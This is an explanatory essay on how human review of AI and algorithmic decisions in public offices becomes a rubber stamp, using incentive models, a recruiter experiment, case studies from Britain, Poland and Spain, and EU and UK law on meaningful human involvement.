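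The result also applies to ordinary spot checks and to schemes that compare one reviewer's answers with another's. If an office re-examines a random sample of decisions and the AI's error rate is 0.5%, a caseworker who accepted every AI decision will pass, on average, 199 of every 200 checks. Few public offices pay caseworkers by the claim, but appraisals and promotions that depend on accuracy figures have the same weakness.

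There are two reasons not to read too much into "without limit". First, the two minimums are very different at realistic error rates. When q falls from 10% to 0.5%, 1/q becomes 20 times as large, but log(1/q) only 2.3 times. A well-designed bonus might therefore stay affordable for a long time, although the proof doesn't show that any scheme reaches the lower minimum. Second, Yin and colleagues assume that an employer can't make a payment negative. Fining a caseworker £417 for each error he let through would give him the same motive as the bonus, and if he checked properly, the office would have to collect the fine only about 100 times in 100,000 claims. The office would still have to find those errors, though, and fear of blame changes what reviewers do in other ways.

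### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for correcting planted errors rather than for overall accuracy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of cases, called sentinel tasks, and pays a bonus each time the reviewer corrects one. The reviewer knows how common these tasks are but not which cases they are.

Suppose 2% of the recommendations in the benefits office's queue are planted errors. Each check then has at least a 1.6% chance of earning the bonus (0.02 × 0.8), so a bonus of about £104 covers the £1.67 each check costs the caseworker. If he checks everything, the office pays out about £167,000 for 100,000 claims, roughly the value of the time he spends. These amounts are the same whether the AI is wrong on 10% of claims or 0.5%, because the chance of meeting a planted error stays at 2%. The office must know the right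 answer to each planted case and stop the wrong decision from going out if the caseworker misses the error.

The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to pick out the planted cases without doing the check. To plant a case, the employer can alter a correct answer, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that don't look like the AI's own. Or it can reuse real mistakes that reviewers have caught. These are harder to recognise as planted, but a very accurate system makes few of them. Yin and colleagues point out that recognition matters less when finding the error is most of the work, as in proofreading, because a reviewer who has found it has already done the check. They also show that reviewers still have an incentive to check if they can guess which cases are planted but can't be certain.

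Yin and colleagues have so far tested the scheme only with simulated reviewers, using survey and protein data. These reviewers knew all the odds and chose their effort to maximise their payoff. Biswas and colleagues found that real people often leave their view of an AI unchanged after feedback, so they may not adjust their effort in the same way.

Bastani and Cachon suggest that an organisation that cannot afford to keep its staff vigilant may reasonably delay adopting a better AI, run it without real oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps staff engaged. They see more promise in systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the benefits AI is wrong on 0.5% of claims overall, but all its errors fall among the 5% of claimants whose pay is irregular. It is then wrong on 10% of those claims, so a caseworker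 who checks only them finds an error about once an hour and misses no more errors than if he checked every claim.

Reviewers seem to adjust their effort to signs of risk. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. That is sensible when the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but otherwise dangerous.

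### A longer queue means fewer checks

The caseworker's private stake explains only part of the problem. A reviewer who cared about every claimant equally would still have to consider the people waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews an AI's drafts as they arrive at random and line up for attention. They begin with the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error after a review of length r:

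p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of error without review, p∞ is the part of that chance that no amount of reviewing would remove, and κ (kappa) measures the reviewer's skill. Each extra minute of review reduces the risk by less than the one before. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, every error can be found, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the first five minutes. The risk then falls from 10% to 2% in those five minutes, and only from 2% to 0.4% in the next five.

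A reviewer can often guess from a draft or its subject how risky it is. The model's reviewer does this and starts checking only if the estimated chance of an error is above

θ / (κK)

where K is the total harm an escaped error does, including harm to the public, and θ (theta) is the cost of using a little more of the reviewer's time. This is the same comparison as in the benefits office. The first moments of review reduce the expected harm at a rate of κ × K × the chance of an error, and they are worth spending only if that exceeds θ. The reviewer then continues until the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold. So a higher threshold means that more drafts go through unread, and also that those the reviewer does read go out with more risk left in them.

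Congestion raises θ because a minute spent on one draft delays every case behind it. The delay grows quickly as a team approaches its capacity. The formula for the average wait includes the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is the share of capacity in use. This factor is 1 when the team is busy 50% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%.

Bartolucci and Vivo work through a case in which the same number of drafts arrives but more of them look risky. The reviewers need more time, the queue lengthens, and each minute of checking causes more delay. The threshold for checking a draft rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%, so a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong, which the reviewers would have checked before, now goes out unread. They check less strictly when more of the drafts are wrong, to keep the combined harm from errors and delays down.

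These figures come from parameters chosen for illustration, so they can't be used to predict what any real office would do. The model also treats the team's capacity as fixed, although in a public office it depends on the budget. More reviewers would lower θ and bring the threshold down again. But an office that brought in AI to clear a backlog is likely to have a high θ from the first day.

Such an office may also save less time than it expects. Uncaught errors come back as complaints and appeals, and Bartolucci and Vivo count this rework as part of the time each case takes. In one of their examples, a case takes an hour by hand and 0.85 hours on average with AI, but people still wait longer with AI unless the workload is heavy, because the few cases that come back take so long that they delay everyone else.

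Errors create later work for the office, which gives it a reason of its own to check claims, but that reason weakens as the AI improves. Say every error that staff miss leads to an appeal that takes them three hours. With an error rate of 10%, an unchecked claim creates 18 minutes of later work on average. A five-minute check that catches 80% of errors cuts this to 3.6 minutes, so the claim takes 8.6 minutes in total instead of 18. With an error rate of 0.5%, an unchecked claim creates less than a minute of later work on average, so the check takes more time than it saves. In practice the office would stop checking sooner than this suggests, because people rarely appeal when it overpays them.

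### Do results get worse when people check less?

Checking an AI's work less can be reasonable. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects done with an AI. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always raises total output, because the worker uses the time saved on each project to do more projects. If the worker overrates the AI and cuts back too much on effort, output can fall as the AI improves. If the worker underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly.

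The benefits office did worse when its AI improved, even though nobody there overrated the software. The office differs from Qi and Wang's model in whose interests the worker serves. Their worker wants as many successful projects as possible, as does everyone else in the model at first, but the caseworker bears only a small part of the harm from a wrong refusal. Reviewers may therefore check too little either because they overrate the AI or because others bear most of the harm from its mistakes. Correcting their beliefs would help only with the first problem.

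Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the main earlier test of these ideas with working professionals. In the experiment, 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview for a software job, based only on their maths ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each one had a right answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

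Dell'Acqua randomly gave the recruiters either no AI or one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate their AI was. They had 12 practice applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI, and then 32 without feedback that counted towards the results. The table shows the estimates for those 32 applications, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

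| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' own accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a gap far too large to put down to chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI at all. The weaker AI seems to have made its users more careful, while those with the better AI worked as usual rather than becoming less attentive. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

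The evidence for the headline finding, that recruiters did worse with the better AI, is much weaker. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.5). The finding comes from a second measure that also counted confidence, which raised recruiters' scores when they were right and lowered them when they were wrong. On that measure, the group with the 75% AI did better (p is about 0.05), and most of its advantage came from recruiters with more experience.

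Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, thinks the experiment makes the wrong comparison. He points out in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, while recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. He thinks the recruiters were too attentive and that the firm should have taken them out of the task.

The follow rates support him. Recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations from the 85% AI, although only about 15 of the 100 were wrong. Their final accuracy was 74.4%, so they must have corrected roughly 8 errors and overturned roughly 18 correct answers, which makes d about 0.5 and f about 0.2. Recruiters with the 75% AI corrected about as many errors as they introduced. These estimates are rough, because the same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the 75% AI caught nearly all of its errors,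 which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time without help.

The objection also reveals a weakness in the theory behind the experiment. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person who makes the effort always reaches the right answer, so any imperfect AI that is good enough to discourage effort leads to some avoidable mistakes. But recruiters working alone misjudged more than a quarter of the candidates. When careful people make more mistakes than the software, getting them to try harder may not help.

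Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the result on time. The instructions differed in their wording as well as their percentages. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that it had performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell whether the percentages or the wording changed their behaviour. If the wording did, an office could perhaps keep its reviewers alert by describing a good system more modestly.

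His main objection is strongest for tasks like this one, where the recruiters had little information about a candidate that the software could not also use. The child-welfare staff in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had information beyond the score, and a caseworker with the payslip in the file may be more like them than like the recruiters. Collins could compare the recruiters with the AI alone only because the survey included a test score for every candidate. A benefits office has no such answer key, and once its caseworkers stop checking, they stop producing the corrections that would show how often the AI is wrong.

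## How review inside an organisation becomes a formality

The caseworker who confirmed the refusal weighed his time against his risk, but his managers had largely determined both. They decided how many claims he had to get through, what he had to type if he disagreed with the AI, and what would happen to him if he was wrong. An office can have a sensible reason for each of these choices and still end up with reviewers who almost never overrule the AI.

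### Spending the savings too early

Organisations often buy a decision system to save time. Before referees in Nevada had started using their tool, officials were predicting that a referee's review would take 10 to 30 minutes. Such a forecast may turn out to be right, but problems start if an office reassigns the time it expects to save before it has measured how long a careful review takes.

Suppose the benefits office used to spend 30 minutes on each of its 100,000 claims, or 50,000 hours a year. Its plan for the AI allows six minutes a claim, one to read the recommendation and five to check it. That comes to 10,000 hours, and the office cuts its staff to match. But the plan leaves out the time needed to redo a claim when a check finds an error. If the AI is wrong on 10% of claims and caseworkers catch 80% of the errors, they have to redo 8% of all claims by hand. At 30 minutes each, this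 adds 4,000 hours, so the real workload is 14,000 hours.

Without more staff, the caseworkers can fit the work into 10,000 hours only by approving about a third of the claims on the recommendation alone. This weakens the review, though nobody in the office decided to weaken it. The managers may not notice, because the claims still go out on time and a caseworker has clicked "confirm" on each one.

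Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that lack of time, productivity targets and pressure to standardise can make it rational for an official to defer to the AI. Spatola, a social psychologist, draws partly on his own experiments, in which people relied more and more on AI help that gave them direct answers. When the AI later made mistakes, the people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious ones. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure these effects in a public office, but the systems below show several of the pressures he describes.

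### Accepting and rejecting at the Home Office

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration case its staff should deal with next, and how. According to the ministry's description in *Decision notice* (ICO, 2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office on a freedom-of-information request, IPIC uses fixed rules to include or exclude cases with certain features and lists the results in order of priority. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, counts IPIC among the AI tools in the immigration system, but the Home Office says it is "not trained", meaning it doesn't learn its rules from data.

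The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to get documents about the tool, including staff training materials. According to its report *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that when officials face heavy backlogs and targets, this design encourages them to approve recommendations uncritically.

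Asking officials to explain rejections is useful because, if twenty of them reject the same kind of recommendation and write down why, the Home Office can find the faulty rule and fix it. It could remove the imbalance by asking for a sentence on acceptances too, though staff in a hurry might paste in the same one every time. The time limits are harder to interpret. An official who accepts too quickly has less time to reverse the decision than one who rejects, but an official who is unsure might reject first because he can still change his mind.

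The Home Office replied that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation where the resulting decision would affect an irregular migrant, and that it encourages staff to reject any action they consider inappropriate. It sets no targets for how many recommendations they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. The ministry checks a random sample of the data from its rules every year.

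This reply answers part of the criticism, because the extra step gives an official another chance to stop, if he treats it as one. But a manager who sets no target for acceptances can still set one for completed cases, and if accepting is quicker, that target also pushes officials to accept. The yearly sample, as the Home Office describes it, tests the data and the rules, so it might not reveal an official who accepts everything.

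The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but it was deciding whether the ministry could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how well staff review the recommendations. It also sided with the ministry in a dispute about what the tool does. Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens a right to stay. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take forward, never whether to grant an application or bail.

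In August 2025 Privacy International went to the ICO again, this time with a data protection complaint. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the complaint runs to 94 pages and also covers a second tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The Home Office used that tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023. Privacy International argues that the tools' "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and it wants the ICO to stop the Home Office from using the tools in immigration enforcement. The training materials show that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, but not how often officials reject them or how often they should. The next section considers whether the review is legally adequate.

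### Spotting a mistake with nowhere to report it

Even when staff notice errors, they may be unable to correct them, as happened with another Home Office system. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border watch-list platform with Helios. Previously, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Under Helios, border staff could not amend records themselves and had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to do this.

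According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), the Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to correct the records. The Home Office acknowledged that others may have reported nothing because they didn't know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after the launch. The ICO found that border staff had wrongly detained people for extra checks because of incorrect information.

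Helios is a watch list, so its users did not review recommendations quite as a caseworker does. But the 87 requests suggest that the staff were paying attention and that the organisation had removed their means of acting on what they saw. Such an office could easily conclude from the lack of corrections that there were no errors. Staff may also stop looking once they learn that their reports change nothing.

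### Poland's job centres

In Poland, clerks rarely overrode a system that profiled unemployed people, and both the number of overrides and the reasons there were so few have been documented. In 2014 the government began to sort people who registered at job centres into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, a scoring system chose the profile from 24 pieces of information. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. The rest came from an interview the clerk conducted at a computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to fit each answer to a list, such as the 22 options for a person's main obstacle to returning to work.

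The first profile, for people likely to find work quickly, covered 2% to 5% of the unemployed. About two-thirds went into the second and could apply for the widest range of help. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, disability or addiction. Job centres offered them little in practice, so someone given the wrong profile could lose most of the available support.

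The system was supposed to advise the clerk, who could accept or refuse the profile it calculated. Early statistics indicate that clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Mostly they had no time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The labour ministry had contributed to the problem. It wanted clerks to have the final say, but it also wanted job centres across the country to decide in a more standard way, which clerks worked against when they used their discretion.

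A high rate of agreement alone does not prove that review is a formality, because nearly all the profiles might have been right. But in Poland, an official evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. Staff with those views are unlikely to have examined the profiles one by one and agreed with nearly all of them. Together with the clerks' reasons, this makes a fairly strong case that much of the review was symbolic.

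Practice varied between job centres. In many, staff in effect left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Staff also adjusted some decisions to suit the unemployed person's wishes. A clerk could presumably do this by choosing different options in the interview, without recording an override. If so, the official override rate understates the clerks' influence, although steering the answers is a poor substitute for checking the result.

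The pressure that ended the system came mostly from outside the job centres. The law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the system had reached their profile or to have a person reconsider it, though many complained through the administrative courts and other general procedures. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom-of-information law and, in one dispute, a court case. It then published them, which helped people understand their profiles and some of them game the result.

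Poland's Supreme Audit Office then found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court on a more formal point, arguing that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018. The government proposed an amendment to abolish the scoring, and profiling ended in 2019.

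In five years of human review, clerks recorded few disagreements with the system. The most effective legal argument against it did not concern those disagreements, and the court did not need to decide whether any profile was wrong or whether any clerk had checked one.

### Spain's risk scores

In VioGén, the Spanish police algorithm, a person also makes the final decision. After a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer enters answers to 35 questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. A statistical model then assigns one of five risk levels. At the higher levels, police may patrol near her home or monitor the attacker's movements, while at the lower levels she mainly gets follow-up calls. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it.

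Sources disagree about the origin of the finding that they keep the score about 95% of the time. A 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, attributes it to Spanish officials. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits an audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. The government had refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors, so the audit's figure may also come from official statistics. Neither article gives the years or the number of assessments behind the figure. It is best read as a rough figure for the original VioGén, which Spain replaced with a new version in 2025.

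It is also hard to tell how many of the accepted scores were wrong. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% with a "low" one reported being harmed again. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women killed after a VioGén assessment and found that 55 had scored negligible or low. (Sanz Gallardo gives 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, and the ministry has not released their scores.) The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others.

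Many deaths would occur in the lower-risk groups even if the score were informative, because most women are in those groups. About 83% of active cases in 2024 were rated as facing little risk, compared with 56% of the 98 women killed. On these figures, a woman with a higher score was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one with a lower score. The comparison is crude, since it sets deaths from earlier years against the 2024 caseload, and police protection may have saved some of the women with higher scores. But it suggests that an officer who ignored VioGén could easily do worse than one who always followed it.

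The case of Lobna Hemid shows why a score like this is difficult to review well. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams and administrators at her children's school who had seen signs of trouble told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them.

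An officer who reread her 35 answers might have found nothing wrong with them. In VioGén, the person who reviews the score is often the person who supplied the information behind it, and he can improve on it only by taking the time to find out something new. But in Seville about 20 new cases arrive each day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her score rose to "extreme" and she got round-the-clock protection.

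A judge can provide a second check but may rely on the same score. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. The next day, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The two human decisions both depended partly on one interview, though they had looked separate.

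Spanish officials defend VioGén by saying that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. But other things also changed over those years. Antonio Pueyo, a psychology professor at the University of Barcelona who works with the programme, says VioGén can help a young, inexperienced officer detect the risk of further violence. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, says its effectiveness remains unclear.

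In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her. Agencies can share information more easily, and some victims receive personal protection plans. Officials called the new version a long-planned update.

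Sanz Gallardo thinks the reform is also meant to give officers more room for their own judgement. More information could well help women like Hemid and Luz, if officers have time to gather it. But the announced changes mainly affect what goes into the score and what protection follows from it. They do little to change how an overworked officer decides whether to keep the score, so there is no strong reason to expect the 95% acceptance rate to fall.

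### Who answers for an override

The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors suggests that overriding the system carries a risk of blame, apart from the time it takes. An official who follows the system and turns out to be wrong can say that she did what everyone does, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she alone is responsible for the decision.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist accused of missing a serious abnormality on a scan. More of them sided against the radiologist when an AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too, although the patient suffered the same harm in both versions. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with an AI's warning even when she thinks it is a false alarm. Lay people judging a written malpractice case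 differ from a supervisor judging a clerk, but the clerks in Poland seem to have expected similar treatment.

Agreeing with the system is not always safe for the reviewer either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the human operator can end up protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the New York Times that systems like VioGén get the credit when they succeed, but people blame a human for not monitoring them properly when they fail.

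Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report that covers VioGén, sees the opposite danger. She says the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing what a victim needs. Both can be true, since an officer can rely on the score to avoid a difficult judgement on an ordinary day and still be blamed after a death because his name is on the form. The Spanish state can also be held responsible. In 2020 Escarraman's family won a verdict against it for failing to assess her risk adequately and protect her.

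A small calculation shows how much blame can matter compared with an awkward screen. Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office has opened the payslips and thinks the refusal is probably wrong. If he considers only his own costs, he will reject it when

p > (B + c) / (A + B)

Here p is the chance he gives that the recommendation is wrong. A is what he personally loses by accepting a wrong recommendation, B is what he loses by rejecting a correct one, and c is the extra work of rejecting.

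Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one are each as bad for the reviewer as losing two hours, and that a rejection takes ten minutes of writing. He then rejects when he is more than about 54% sure that the recommendation is wrong, so the writing barely affects him. If either mistake is only as bad as losing ten minutes, he gains nothing by rejecting even a recommendation he knows is wrong. An explanation box is therefore most harmful where reviewers have little at stake. If a wrong acceptance is again as bad as losing two hours, but a wrong rejection is as bad as losing eight because his manager will want to know why he departed from the system, he has to be about 82% sure before he rejects.

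At that threshold, a caseworker who is 70% sure that the bonus explains the high payslip will still confirm the refusal. The error gets through even though he found it. He also has less reason to open the next claimant's payslips, since he would seldom act on what he found.

Blame can also push people towards overriding, as it may have done with Kentucky's elected judges. Which way it pushes them depends on which mistakes come to light and who hears about them. In the benefits office, a wrong override that pays someone too much may turn up in an audit, with the caseworker's written explanation attached, while a wrong refusal that he confirmed will probably stay hidden unless the claimant appeals. The office could try to correct this imbalance by holding him equally responsible for both, but it would first have to find the errors he let through.

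## What the law counts as real human review

The woman who lost a benefit because of a one-off bonus has different legal rights depending on whether her caseworker reviewed the refusal before confirming it. If he clicked "confirm" without looking at her case, data protection law may treat the refusal as a machine's decision, which gives her extra protection. She loses most of that protection if he read her payslips and misjudged them, because a person then made the decision.

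In the EU, this divide comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), the article restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, such as refusing them a social benefit. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

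Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations have been able since 5 February 2026 to fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and bring in a human if she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include most decisions on disability benefits.

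Once a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, these rules stop applying, and the specific right to a human's attention no longer applies either. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for local government in London, points out that other duties continue.

### Why a nominal reviewer pays

An office can therefore gain by having a reviewer who does very little. Suppose the benefits office refuses 30,000 of its 100,000 claims and openly leaves the decisions to its AI. If 10% of the refused claimants ask for a human and each request takes an hour, the office spends 3,000 hours a year on them. If it instead has staff spend one minute on each claim clicking "confirm", and says that a person made every decision, it spends about 1,700 hours and doesn't have to offer anyone a second look. Refused claimants are then worse off than if there were no reviewer, although they can still appeal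 in the ordinary way.

The law doesn't allow token human review. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be "not a token review", and the ICO told British organisations in 2019 that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. But the claimant sees only a letter, and the office holds any record of what the reviewer did. Until a regulator or court asks for that record, a token review protects the office about as well as a real one.

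Many organisations seem to overstate the human role in their systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) says that many classify them as "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. It also cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO looked more closely at hiring, dealing with more than 30 employers. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that many of them called their software decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may have been more careful than most.

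### Britain's test for each decision

The British law does not define "meaningful", except that anyone judging it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, goes further. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change, before it takes effect
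- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria every time. It rejects occasional spot checks, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. People who only built the system or typed in the data don't count as reviewers. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

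In the understaffed benefits office from the previous section, caseworkers approved about a third of claims on the recommendation alone. On the ICO's reading, only those decisions count as automated, although every claimant gets the same letter. About 33,000 people a year would have extra rights, and without good records even the office couldn't tell who they were.

The duty also stays the same as the AI improves. With an error rate of 0.5%, a five-minute check on every claim takes the office more than 8,000 hours a year and catches about 400 errors. British law now gives such an office the more honest option of admitting that the machine decides and moving its staff to contested cases. That could be a better use of staff time, but they would hear little about overpayments.

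It is still unclear whether Home Office staff review IPIC's recommendations well enough to meet the test. They have the authority to reject a recommendation, but the training materials don't show whether they weigh the data each time. The Home Office might also avoid the test altogether, because the draft guidance excludes systems that simply apply a rule a person has already set, which is roughly how it describes IPIC.

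The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* gives the police more discretion. A force can withhold the safeguards where it needs to, for example to protect an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as is practicable. A suspect might never hear about such a decision, so this review could be his main protection. The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision would pass even if the officer who could have rejected it never read the recommendation.

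Ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to write the ICO's criteria into law, or to approve a kind of review that fails those criteria.

### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has looked at how much a person relies on the machine. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores that banks use to decide whether to lend. In December 2023 the court ruled that the score itself can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo explains. Having a bank employee sign the refusal afterwards doesn't necessarily take the case out of Article 22.

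The ruling makes a nominal reviewer less useful, but its "draws strongly" test is hard to apply. VioGén's 95% agreement rate, for example, doesn't show how strongly Spanish police draw on its score. The ruling wouldn't apply to them directly anyway, because a separate EU directive governs data protection in policing. SCHUFA's scores passed from one company to another, and a court might reason differently about an office that runs both the system and the review. British courts don't have to follow the ruling.

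In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. An organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it thinks these are a trade secret, it must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. A claimant could then learn how the AI had treated her bonus, but she might still not learn whether the caseworker had opened her payslips.

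### What the Uber fine decided

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber, the ride-hailing company. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Article 22 applies to public offices as well as private businesses like Uber.

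The Dutch regulator classed Uber's driver deactivations as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that cooperated on the case. The Dutch regulator therefore seems not to have needed to judge the quality of Uber's reviewers, although Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) suggests that it did by describing the problem as a lack of "adequate human review". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first.

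So the decision doesn't show what would have happened if someone at Uber had approved every suspension in three seconds. The authority's draft guidance of March 2025 suggests this wouldn't have been enough. It says people who assess an algorithm's result must have real power to overrule it and use that power when they should, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

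Uber has appealed. The company says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them, as Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*. A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to appoint a reviewer, but much less reason to appoint a good one unless regulators also punish token review.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may let machines make decisions. The proposal would allow this even where a human could have made the decision, PPC Land reports.

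### A law that names automation bias

The EU's AI Act instead bases its duties mainly on what a system is for, and its high-risk category includes many systems used in benefits, policing and immigration. An office can't avoid Article 14, on human oversight, just by having someone sign each decision. As Crick (2026) summarises it in *Human rights in the loop*, the article requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be aware of its limits and of automation bias, and to be able, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop its output.

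These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027.

Naming automation bias in law is useful, but awareness alone may not change much. The instructions in *Looks Fine to Me* warned participants about silent defects, and most still missed them in the first round. The power to override the system matters more, though the Polish clerks had it and seldom used it.

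### A reviewer with a mind of her own

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, reports the committee's reasoning that a reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach an objective view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. Crick adds that the reviewer must also have permission to act on that view and enough time to do it.

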